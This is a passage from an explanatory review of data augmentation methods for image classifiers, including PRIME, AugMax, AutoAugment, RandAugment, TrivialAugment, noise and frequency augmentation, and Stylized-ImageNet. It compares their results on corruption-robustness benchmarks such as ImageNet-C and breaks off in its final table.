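- **Space.** Each pixel takes its value from a slightly displaced position. The displacements vary smoothly across the image and vanish at its borders, so the picture warps like a rubber sheet.
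- **Colour.** A random curve maps each colour value to a new one.

For a colour value v between 0 and 1, the curve is

$$\gamma(v)=v+\sum_{n=0}^{K}\beta_n\sin(\pi n v),$$

where the β's are random numbers that set the strength, and K limits how fast the curve can wiggle. Modas and colleagues allowed values of n up to about 500. At such values two nearly identical shades can end up far apart, and a smooth patch of sky turns speckled.

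Within each family, PRIME draws changes from the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes as little as possible beyond a chosen strength and smoothness. Modas and colleagues set the range of strengths by eye, aiming for the strongest distortion that left the content recognisable. PRIME then applies short chains of changes and blends the results with the original image, as AugMix does.

The families were tested separately with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The figures are accuracies on corrupted images for models trained without a consistency loss.

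| Changes in training | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 27.3% | 48.6% | 54.8% | 62.6% |
| Frequency only | 64.1% | 60.7% | 55.4% | 66.6% | 72.9% |
| Space only | 53.8% | 30.1% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Colour only | 59.9% | 67.4% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 67.1% |
| All three | 68.8% | 78.8% | 58.3% | 66.0% | 74.8% |

Each family helps with different corruptions. The colour changes raised accuracy on noisy images from 27.3% to 67.4%, although PRIME does not add noise directly. Modas and colleagues attribute this largely to blending. They show that blended colour changes can look like noise, blended warps like zoom blur, and blended filters like changes in brightness or contrast.

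They also measured how closely the augmented images resembled the corrupted ones. For each of 1,000 photographs, they made 100 augmented versions and found the one closest to each corrupted version, using the distance between features extracted by a separately trained network. The average distance, in thousandths, was 25.4 for the unedited photographs, 20.6 for AugMix's edits without blending and 17.5 with blending. For PRIME, it was 10.6 without blending and 7.7 with blending.

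On full ImageNet, PRIME did much better than AugMix. With a ResNet-50, the mCE was 76.7 for standard training, 65.3 for AugMix and 57.5 for PRIME, which didn't use the consistency loss in this test. Clean accuracy was 76.1%, 77.5% and 77.0%, in the same order. The distance measurements suggest that part of PRIME's advantage may come from training images that happen to look like the ones in ImageNet-C.

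PRIME can also lower accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet-100 it scored 85.9%, against 88.0% for standard training and 88.7% for AugMix. When Modas and colleagues increased the strength of all the changes together, accuracy rose on corrupted images but fell on clean ones. Past a certain strength, it fell on both.

PRIME and AugMix add little computing time. On ImageNet-100, training with PRIME took 1.27 times as long as standard training, and training with AugMix took 1.20 times as long. Training on four PRIME copies of each image, made once beforehand, gave 67.2% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 68.8% when making new copies at every step.

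### AugMax: choosing the hardest blend

AugMax keeps AugMix's random edits but chooses the blending weights to make the network fail, so that the images are both varied and hard to classify. Wang and colleagues argue that AugMix images are varied but mostly easy, because few of them lie near the boundary between two classes. Adversarial examples lie near that boundary but resemble one another too closely.

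The program first makes the three edited copies as AugMix does. It then looks for the weights that maximise the loss:

$$(m^*,w^*)=\arg\max_{m,\,w}\;L\big(f(x_{\text{augmix}}(m,w)),\,y\big).$$

It starts from random mixing weights and adjusts them in five small steps on ImageNet, or ten on smaller images, each time in the direction that raises the loss. The network then trains on both the original image and the hardest blend, with a consistency loss as before.

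Such hard images disrupt the network's normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals using their average and spread over a batch. Wang and colleagues therefore added DuBIN, a layer that keeps separate statistics for original and augmented images and normalises half of the channels for each image individually. On CIFAR-10-C, a Wide ResNet scored 89.0% with AugMix, 89.7% with AugMix and DuBIN, and 90.7% with AugMax and DuBIN. A little under half of the improvement therefore came from the layer, and the rest from the harder blends.

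Across three networks, AugMax with DuBIN beat AugMix on CIFAR-10-C by 0.9 to 3.0 points. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where the mean corruption error (mCE) of a ResNet-18 improved only from 83.1 to 82.6. Its clean accuracy dropped from 68.1% to 67.6%, and each pass through the data took 45% longer.

It also matters which choices are adversarial. When Wang and colleagues chose the strengths of the edits adversarially as well as the weights, accuracy on CIFAR-100-C fell to 38.7%. In the same comparison, standard training reached 48.5% and AugMax, which chooses only the weights adversarially, reached 64.0%. A plausible explanation is that adversarially chosen strengths push edits towards their extremes, whereas adversarially chosen weights still give a blend that lies between the original and three randomly edited copies.

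### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most of the results so far are from 2019 and 2021 and used networks that are now outdated. In recent comparisons, AugMix still beats standard training, but it is no longer the strongest method, and simpler methods often do better.

In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with several methods. TrivialAugment, in the table below, applies one random edit at a random strength to each image.

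| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C (mCE) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7% | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7% | 70.3 |
| Modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 |

AugMix gained 3.9 points here, about a third of its original gain. Yang and colleagues trained for 90 passes instead of 180 and used the standard PyTorch module, which blends the images but does not add the consistency loss. The modern recipe trains for 600 passes with TrivialAugment, Mixup, CutMix and other techniques. A similar recipe with ConvNeXt-base, a larger and newer network, reached an mCE of 53.6, lower than PRIME's score with a ResNet-50.

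On the small images of CIFAR-100-C, *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy of 48.1% with standard training, 63.0% with AugMix and 65.0% with TrivialAugment. TrivialAugment has a slight advantage in such tests because its usual edits include changes of brightness and contrast, which AugMix leaves out. NoisyMix, which combines AugMix and its consistency loss with noise and Mixup, reached 72.4%. Siedel and colleagues raised the record to 74.9% by training partly on generated images and repainting some of the pictures in artistic styles. Adding AugMix's consistency loss to their method lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on CIFAR-100-C and by 2.9 points on a corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with small pictures.

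AugMix did better when Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, used it to train existing networks further. On a vision transformer it lowered the mCE from 69.5 to 62.4, and clean error from 20.1% to 17.8%. That was the lowest mCE among the four established methods they tried, though sharpness-aware minimisation, which changes the training algorithm and leaves the images alone, came close at 63.9. On a ResNet-50, AugMix lowered the mCE from 89.1 to 83.2. (These scores are much higher than other studies report for the same network, so only the differences are informative.)

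Wiemann and colleagues then followed every five clean training passes with one in which they added noise to every image. Combined with AugMix, this lowered the transformer's mCE further, to 60.8. Noise is one of the tested corruptions, but the score also improved by one point with the noise tests left out.

None of these recent comparisons includes PRIME or AugMax, so it is unclear whether PRIME's large lead over AugMix would hold with current networks and longer training.

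## Does searching for an augmentation policy beat choosing edits at random?

AugMix draws its edits at random from a list that came from AutoAugment, which searches for the edits to use and how often and how strongly to apply them. The search optimizes only accuracy on clean images, so any benefit on shifted data is a by-product. Later methods dropped most or all of the search and did as well on clean images. Which method does better on corrupted images has depended on the dataset.

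### How AutoAugment searches

*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) built each policy from five pairs of edits. For every training image, the program picks one pair at random and applies its two edits in order. Each edit has a type (one of 16, such as rotating or changing the brightness), a probability of being used (11 levels) and a strength (10 levels). This gives 16 × 11 × 10 = 1,760 options per edit and about 2.9 × 10³² possible policies.

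The search looks for the policy Q whose trained network does best on held-out images:

$$Q^*=\arg\max_{Q}\;\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{val}}(\theta_Q).$$

Here $\theta_Q$ stands for the parameters that result from training with policy Q, and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{val}}$ is accuracy on validation images set aside from the training data. Nothing in the formula refers to a different camera, hospital or kind of noise. The search repeats four steps:

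1. A small network, the controller, makes 30 choices: a type, a probability and a strength for each of ten edits.
2. A second network trains from scratch with that policy.
3. Its accuracy on the validation images becomes the controller's reward.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the controller so that choices followed by high accuracy become more likely.

The controller tries about 15,000 policies per dataset. The program then joins the five best into a final policy of 25 pairs.

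To save time, Cubuk and colleagues ran the search on only 4,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 6,000 images from 120 classes of ImageNet. It still took about 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet, or roughly seven and twenty months on a single GPU.

The search often found sensible policies. On photographs of house numbers, good policies frequently inverted the colours, which doesn't change the digit, but on CIFAR-10 they almost never did.

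### RandAugment and TrivialAugment

In *RandAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) reduced the search to two numbers, the number of edits per image (N) and a strength that all edits share (M). The program draws the N edits at random from a list of 14, with equal probability. Finding N and M takes only a few training runs. For one network on CIFAR-100, they tried eight combinations and chose N = 2 and M = 14.

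Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, removed the search. For each image, their program picks one edit and one strength from 0 to 30, both uniformly at random. The table shows what each method might do to a single photograph.

| Method | Fixed before training | Example for one image |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 25 pairs of edits with probabilities and strengths | Draw the pair "rotate (probability 0.7, strength 2), shift sideways (probability 0.3, strength 9)" |
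| RandAugment | N = 2, M = 14 | Draw "shear" and "posterise", and apply both at strength 14 |
| TrivialAugment | Nothing | Draw "rotate" and strength 10, and turn the image by 10° |

The AutoAugment pair in the table comes from the CIFAR-10 policy. The pair applies both edits 21% of the time, only the rotation 49%, only the shift 9%, and neither 21%.

### Clean accuracy

Müller and Hutter compared the methods' published results with their own runs of TrivialAugment and standard training. The search overhead is relative to training the final network once.

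| Method | Search cost | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 82.2% | 77.2% |
| AutoAugment | 40–800× | 82.9% | 77.6% |
| RandAugment | 4–80× | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 1× | 82.7% | 77.6% |
| TrivialAugment | none | 84.3% | 78.1% |

Much of TrivialAugment's lead on CIFAR-100 comes from allowing stronger edits, such as rotations of up to 135° instead of 30°. With RandAugment's milder ranges it scored 83.5%, while AutoAugment and RandAugment reached 82.9% and 83.1% in the same code. When Müller and Hutter added blurring, smoothing and flips, including upside-down ones, accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers. TrivialAugment therefore still depends on people to choose sensible edits and ranges.

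The compute-heavy search may have gained so little partly because it used small stand-in tasks. In the RandAugment experiments, Cubuk and colleagues found that larger networks and larger training sets do best with stronger edits, so a policy tuned on a few thousand images may be too weak for the full dataset. With EfficientNet-B7, a much larger network than ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy was 84.0% with standard augmentation, 84.4% with AutoAugment and 85.0% with RandAugment.

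An early test had favoured the search. On CIFAR-10, Cubuk and colleagues measured an error of 2.6% with the AutoAugment policy. Random policies from the same search space averaged 3.1%, no better than Cutout alone. But each random policy stayed fixed for a whole training run. RandAugment and TrivialAugment draw new edits for every image, and the added variety may explain why they did better.

Other searches changed the procedure or the goal:

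- *Fast AutoAugment* trains networks on unedited images, then looks for edits that leave their predictions on held-out images correct.
- *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) learns a schedule, so that the edits change as training proceeds.
- *Adversarial AutoAugment* rewards policies that make the network fail on its training images. Under the same training set-up, Müller and Hutter found that TrivialAugment matched it to within about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

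### Searched and random policies on corrupted images

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that AutoAugment raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 86%, although clean accuracy rose by less than one point. They had removed brightness and contrast changes from the policy because the benchmark tests both.

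Some overlap probably remained between AutoAugment's edits and the test corruptions. Its "sharpness" edit blurs the image at low settings, and one of the 25 pairs in its CIFAR-10 policy applies the edit twice at such settings. Accuracy on images with Gaussian blur rose from 73% to 88%. But blurring is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since accuracy also rose from 54% to 86% on impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

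Hendrycks and colleagues went further and removed every edit that AugMix leaves out. The searched policy then lowered CIFAR-10-C error by only 3 points on a different Wide ResNet, compared with about 9 in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. The table compares this policy with Hendrycks and colleagues' random chains, which use the same reduced list of edits without blending or a consistency loss.

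| Training | CIFAR-10-C error (Wide ResNet) | CIFAR-100-C error (Wide ResNet) | ImageNet-C mCE (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% | 80.6 |
| Searched policy | 23.9% | 49.6% | 72.7 |
| Random edits | 17.0% | 43.6% | 76.1 |

Random edits clearly outperformed the searched policy on the small images, but the searched policy did better on ImageNet. No experiment has isolated the cause, though the policies suggest some possible explanations.

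One possible reason random edits beat AutoAugment's policy on CIFAR-10 is that the policy consists mostly of colour edits. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) reports that geometric edits helped considerably against motion blur, while colour edits did not help at all. However, AutoAugment's ImageNet policy is just as lopsided. In both policies, only 7 of the 25 pairs of edits contain a rotation, shear or shift.

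Removing the overlapping edits also affected 10 of the 25 pairs in the CIFAR-10 policy, but only 7 in the ImageNet policy. The ImageNet policy kept "equalise", an edit that changes an image's contrast by spreading its brightness values more evenly. Equalise occurs in 14 of the ImageNet policy's pairs and 7 of the CIFAR-10 policy's.

This fits part of the ImageNet-C result. About a third of the searched policy's lead over random edits comes from fog, brightness and contrast, all of which change the range of tones in a picture. Almost another third comes from pixelation alone, which equalising does not obviously help with. The corruption error for pixelation was 57 with the searched policy and 73 with random edits.

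Longer training may also have helped the searched policy on ImageNet. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, TrivialAugment did well on ImageNet-C with half as many training passes. This is not a clean test either, because TrivialAugment's edits overlap with the tested corruptions, but it gives little reason to think that ImageNet needs a searched policy.

### Evidence from natural shifts

The AutoAugment paper includes one test on a natural shift, a newly collected set of CIFAR-10 test images. Error on this set was 4.4% with AutoAugment, compared with 7.7% for the best earlier result from the same type of network. On the original test set, the errors were about 1.5% and 3.1%. Error roughly halved on both sets, so the improvement on the new set may be no more than the higher clean accuracy would predict. Cubuk and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness, and the new set was meant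 to resemble the old one closely.

In broader tests, no method was reliably best. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, found that the benefits of AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix varied across six datasets, including hospital and wildlife images.

More recent experiments use a harder setting, where a model trains on only one domain and is tested on new ones. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (Cho and Chunara, 2025) compares RandAugment with methods that learn their augmentations for this purpose. In one test, networks trained on photographs had to recognise the same classes in art, cartoons and sketches. The table shows their accuracy and includes PDEN, the learned augmentation method that did best on average.

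| Training | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.4% | 42.7% | 42.0% | 46.4% |
| RandAugment | 49.1% | 41.8% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| PDEN | 57.4% | 45.8% | 65.0% | 56.1% |
| RandAugment + weight averaging | 57.0% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 58.4% |

RandAugment raised average accuracy, but the gain came entirely from sketches, and accuracy fell on art and cartoons. PDEN improved on standard training in all three domains. Learning augmentations that prepare a model for new domains can therefore work better than choosing edits at random, but it requires extra computation during training.

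Cho and Chunara argue that random edits do badly because learning from one edit undoes what the network learned from another. They trained a network on handwritten digits turned 45° one way, then retrained it on digits turned 45° the other way. Accuracy on the first set fell from about 99% to 25%. The experiment exaggerates the problem, since ordinary augmentation mixes its edits throughout training.

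Their remedy keeps the random edits. At regular intervals, it takes the 80% of the network's parameters that have changed most and averages them with their earlier values. With this averaging, RandAugment beat PDEN, but PDEN did not get the same averaging, so the comparison does not show that random edits are better in themselves. *PEER pressure* (2025), which redraws RandAugment's two settings during training and also averages parameters, likewise reports beating more elaborate augmentation methods designed for training on a single domain.

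### Searching with the shift as the goal

A search can target a specific shift if some data from the new conditions are available. *Multi-Objective Optimization for Synthetic-to-Real Style Transfer* (2026) looks for one sequence of edits that makes a whole set of computer-generated images resemble a target set of real ones. It scores candidates without training a new model for each, which avoids most of the computation AutoAugment requires. But it requires a known target, whereas AutoAugment and RandAugment can be used without knowing where the model will be deployed.

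Searched policies can also be useful after training. *Greedy Policy Search* (2020) chooses edits to apply to each test image, and the model combines its predictions for several versions of the image. Although the search used only clean validation images, the resulting policies beat RandAugment on ImageNet-C in most cases, even when RandAugment used the strength that worked best on clean images.

### Learned policies and training recipes in 2025 and 2026

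Newer methods adjust the edits during training instead of searching beforehand. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (Xiao, Yu and Yu, 2025) estimates how difficult each image is and chooses its edits accordingly. Its reported accuracy on ImageNet is 78.3%, close to TrivialAugment's published 78.1%.

*Ctrl-A* (Christensen, Bench and colleagues, 2026) controls the strength of each edit separately. After every five passes through the data, it applies each edit at a range of strengths to 1,000 validation images and records how far accuracy falls. Edits that reduce accuracy more get a lower maximum strength. It also strengthens all edits when the network fits its training data too easily, and weakens them when the network fits the data poorly.

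With the same list of edits, the method scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.6% for TrivialAugment. On CIFAR-100, it scored 84.4%, compared with 84.0%. Christensen and colleagues found that the usual CIFAR-10 set-up can hide differences between methods because it also applies a large Cutout square to every image. When they removed Cutout, extended training from 200 to 500 passes and changed a few other settings, their method led by 98.2% to 97.9%. These benchmarks all measure clean accuracy, so the finer control remains untested under natural shift.

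Choosing edits at random has also become standard practice; the modern ImageNet recipe, for example, uses TrivialAugment. This approach suits image classification, but Müller and Hutter found that TrivialAugment does not work without tuning for object detection, where a model must also locate each object.

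## What do noise, frequency and style augmentation change in a network?

Most edits in AutoAugment and AugMix change an image's geometry or colours. Researchers also add random noise or regular wave patterns to images, or give them the brushwork of a painting. These changes alter fine detail and texture, so they affect which information in an image a network relies on. This helps explain why training on one disturbance can make a network more robust to some corruptions and less robust to others.

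### Low and high spatial frequencies

Any image is a sum of waves, which are patterns of light and dark stripes. Each wave has a spacing, a direction, a strength (its amplitude) and a position (its phase), which the Fourier transform computes. Widely spaced stripes have a low spatial frequency and make up gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground. Closely spaced stripes have a high frequency and make up edges, fur and other fine detail.

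Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness 200 and 100. The low-frequency part is their average, 150, and the high-frequency part is each pixel's difference from that average, +50 and −50. Blurring both pixels to 150 removes the high-frequency part. Fog that adds 40 to both changes only the low-frequency part. Random noise changes both parts.

In photographs, low frequencies are much stronger than high ones, but noise that is independent at every pixel is equally strong at all frequencies. As the noise increases, it therefore hides fine detail long before it hides the broad layout.

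Networks can classify images from coarse colour or fine detail alone. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures reduced to simple blobs of colour, and accuracy could exceed 30%. When the pictures kept only fine detail, so faint that people can hardly see it, accuracy could exceed 50%.

### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map shows how strongly each frequency disturbs a network. To make one, Yin and colleagues add a single wave to the test images, measure the error rate, and repeat this for every wave:

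$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

Here X is a test image and $U_{i,j}$ is a wave of standard size, whose spacing and direction depend on i and j. The number v sets the wave's strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. The colour of each point on the map shows the error rate for one wave, with the lowest frequencies in the centre and the highest at the edges.

On CIFAR-10, v was 4. This changes a typical pixel by 4/√1024, or an eighth of the brightness range, when spread over the 32 × 32 pixels of a colour channel. A network with standard training withstood only the lowest frequencies. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the AugMix network also withstood these and was far more robust to middle and high frequencies. On ImageNet, some waves that changed a typical pixel by about a tenth of the range reduced a network's accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects.

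### The trade-off with Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise adds a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution, to every pixel. Yin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with this noise added, varying its standard deviation from zero to a tenth of the brightness range. For comparison, they trained another network whose input images first passed through a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. The table gives the networks' accuracy.

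| Test images | Standard | Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 60.0% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 89.3% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 86.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% |
| All corruptions, average | 77.3% | 82.9% | 83.0% |

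Noise training greatly improved accuracy on noise and some blurs, but reduced it slightly on motion blur and severely on fog and reduced contrast. Average accuracy rose by more than five points. The mean corruption error, here relative to the standard network, fell only from 100 to 98, because it averages ratios of errors and the error on fog nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%.

A ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed the same pattern. Accuracy rose from 45% to 70% on Gaussian noise, but fell from 57% to 47% on fog and from 44% to 36% on low contrast.

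Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off in terms of frequency. Noise makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to ignore it and rely more on low frequencies. This makes the network more robust to blur, which mostly removes fine detail, but less robust to fog and contrast changes, which mostly alter low frequencies. The low-pass filter produced a similar pattern of gains and losses without any noise in training, which supports this explanation. The heat maps also support it, showing that noise training made the network much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the very lowest.

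Training on low-frequency noise can make a network worse at handling fog, even though fog is mostly low-frequency. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, so a heat map is a poor guide to how a network will handle fog. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can do without high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of the content of a photograph.

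### Keeping the fine detail: Patch Gaussian

Adding noise to the whole image lowers accuracy on clean images because it also teaches the network to discard useful detail. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) adds noise only inside a randomly placed square. The method is equivalent to whole-image noise when the square is very large, and resembles Cutout when the square is small and the noise is strong enough to hide what is beneath it.

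On CIFAR-10, the square was 25 pixels wide and the noise had a standard deviation of up to the full brightness range. The table gives results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On the CIFAR-10-C scale, the standard network's error is 100.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10-C error | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C (mCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 100 | 76.4% | 75.3 |
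| Noise everywhere | 94.1% | 88.7 | 75.6% | 73.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 79.7 | 76.0% | 71.4 |

Excluding the noise tests, the CIFAR-10-C score (lower is better) was 85.8 for Patch Gaussian and 99.5 for noise added to the whole image, so only Patch Gaussian helped much against other corruptions. ResNet-50 lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy, although the paper is titled "Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation". The larger ResNet-200 lost none, and its mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 67.5 to 60.4.

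Heat maps of the first layer suggest how Patch Gaussian works. In a network trained with strong noise across the whole image, this layer hardly responded to high frequencies, so later layers received little fine detail. With Patch Gaussian, the first layer still responded to high frequencies, but these disturbed the final prediction less than in a standard network. When Gontijo Lopes and colleagues removed low frequencies from the test images, the Patch Gaussian network performed as well as the standard one, while the network trained with noise everywhere failed. Patch Gaussian had left part of each training image clean, so fine detail remained useful to the network.

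The method also helped in object detection, raising a detector's average precision from 33.2 to 34.2 on clean photographs and from 11.6 to 26.1 on noisy ones.

### Tuned and adversarial noise

Noise over the whole image can work well if the training keeps enough clean examples. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. They added strong noise to half the images in each batch and left the rest clean, whereas Yin and colleagues had added noise to every image. The noise worked best with a standard deviation of about half the brightness range, and one fixed value worked better than a mixture of weaker ones.

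They then replaced Gaussian noise with noise that a small second network, the generator, learns to make as harmful as possible. The two networks train against each other:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big],\qquad \|\delta\|=\varepsilon.$$

The generator's parameters φ determine the distribution $p_\phi$ from which the noise δ comes. Its total size ε is fixed, so the generator can't win by simply making the noise stronger. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, the noise does not depend on the image. This method, called Adversarial Noise Training (ANT), runs as follows:

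1. The generator adjusts its noise to raise the classifier's loss.
2. The classifier trains on a batch in which 50% of images are clean, 30% carry the current noise and 20% carry noise from earlier versions of the generator.
3. At intervals, a new generator starts from scratch, in case the old one has settled on a weak kind of noise.

The earlier noise keeps the classifier from forgetting what it has learned. Without it, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 48.9% instead of 51.1%.

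| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Without the noise tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 43.6% | 43.7% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Tuned Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| ANT | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |

Most of the gain came from tuning ordinary noise. Learning the noise added 1.7 points overall but only 0.6 points on corruptions other than noise, where AugMix remained better. ANT had a larger effect on robustness to noise. Learned noise caused errors in the standard network at about 40% of the size Gaussian noise needed. After ANT, learned noise had to be six times as large as before to cause errors.

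In a variant of ANT, neighbouring pixels can share a disturbance, which produces small specks. It did better on snow, which the specks resemble.

These results qualify the trade-off that Yin and colleagues found. Tuned noise raised average accuracy on the non-noise corruptions by almost five points, though accuracy on fog could still have fallen. Hendrycks and colleagues, who collected ImageNet-R, give separate figures for speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor. Training with it lowered the corruption error from 80 to 51 on Gaussian noise and from 71 to 70 on contrast, and left it at 66 on fog. So noise training does not always make a network worse on fog. Adversarial training did much worse, raising the error to 118 on fog and 111 on contrast.

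Alternating clean and noisy data still helps newer networks, as Wiemann and colleagues found with a vision transformer in 2026.

### Augmenting with waves

A heat map adds waves to test images, and the same waves can serve as training data. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, add a different random wave to each colour channel:

$$x'_c=\mathrm{clamp}\big(x_c+\sigma_c A_{f_c,\omega_c}\big),\qquad c\in\{R,G,B\}.$$

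A is a wave with frequency f and direction ω, both drawn uniformly. Its strength σ is drawn from an exponential distribution, so most waves are weak and a few are strong. "Clamp" limits values to the valid brightness range. The result looks like a photograph behind coloured stripes.

The network trains on these images alongside ordinary or conventionally augmented ones, and the loss is the average over the two sets. Like AugMax, the method uses separate normalisation layers for the striped images, but it doesn't search for the hardest example as AugMax does. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

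| Other augmentation | Clean accuracy: without waves | with waves | ImageNet-C (mCE): without waves | with waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 76.5% | 76.7 | 68.0 |
| AugMix | 74.7% | 75.6% | 72.0 | 62.9 |
| TrivialAugment | 75.9% | 76.6% | 71.7 | 63.1 |
| PRIME | 72.1% | 74.5% | 64.9 | 59.2 |

Adding waves lowered the mCE by 6 to 9 points whatever else the network trained on, and also raised clean accuracy. PRIME's score is worse here than the 57.5 that Modas and colleagues reported, so scores should only be compared within the table. Heat maps for a smaller network, ResNet-18, show that it still had weaknesses at low and medium-to-high frequencies after training with PRIME or TrivialAugment. Adding waves reduced these weaknesses, especially at medium-to-high frequencies.

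When the striped images passed through the ordinary layers of the ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell from 68.9% to 66.7% and the mCE hardly changed, from 84.7 to 84.4. With separate layers, clean accuracy fell only to 68.2% and the mCE improved to 81.0. The method needs about twice the computation of standard training.

### Dividing the work between two networks

The trade-off matters less if separate networks handle different frequencies. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) train one network for high-frequency corruptions and another for low-frequency ones, then average their predictions.

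The high-frequency network trains with noise, blur and a penalty on its first layer. This layer turns the image into grids of numbers, and the penalty adds up how much each number differs from its neighbours to the right and below, so the layer learns smoother responses. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, adding only this penalty to AugMix lowered the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%, but raised the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8%. It also raised error on the fog, brightness and contrast corruptions.

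The second network was trained with contrast changes, which made it robust to low-frequency corruptions. Training with the random "fog noise" of Yin and colleagues had not done this, perhaps because fog noise disturbs a photograph's layout, which a contrast change preserves. Contrast is also one of the tested corruptions, so some of the robustness comes from training on a corruption used in the test. Averaging the two networks' outputs improved accuracy on corrupted images without lowering it on clean ones, but it requires running both networks.

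*Robustmix* (2023) addresses the balance of frequencies within one network. With a ResNet-50, it reports an mCE of 61.2 and a clean error 0.8 points below the baseline's. Mixup lowered clean error by 1.9 points, but its mCE was up to 6 points worse.

### Repainting photographs: Stylized-ImageNet

Noise and blur damage texture, which networks trained on ImageNet rely on heavily. In 2019, a team led by Robert Geirhos tried to weaken that reliance with Stylized-ImageNet, in which a style-transfer network repaints each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A cat keeps its outline and its label, but its fur may turn into thick brushstrokes. Since the brushstrokes are unrelated to the class, a network trained on these images has to rely on other features.

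Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on both the original and the repainted images as a comparison for AugMix. The mCE fell from 80.6 to 73.3, but clean error rose from 23.9% to 27.2%. Repainting helped against both noise and low-frequency corruptions, unlike Gaussian noise augmentation in the experiments by Yin and colleagues. The error fell from 79 to 69 on Gaussian noise, from 75 to 69 on fog and from 79 to 69 on contrast. Combining repainting with AugMix gave an mCE of 64.9 and a clean error of 25.2%, compared with 68.4 and 22.4% for AugMix alone.

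How much clean accuracy drops depends on the training schedule. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues list a version that was trained further on ordinary photographs. Its clean accuracy was 76.7%, slightly above the standard network's 76.4%, but its mCE was 73.8, not far below the standard network's 75.3. The further training may have restored some of the reliance on texture.

### Does attention to shape explain the gain?

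Geirhos's team attributed the robustness to a stronger shape bias, a tendency to classify by outline instead of texture. They measured this bias with cue-conflict images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. If a network answers "cat" rather than "elephant", it has classified the image by shape.

Training on stylized images strengthens a network's shape bias, but it also makes the training data more varied, and either could cause the gain in robustness. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two using edge maps, which are black-and-white outline drawings without texture. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes. Each augmented network trained first on altered images, then on a mixture of these and ordinary photographs. All had about 87% accuracy on clean images.

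| Special training images | Classified by shape, of 100 | Classified by texture, of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
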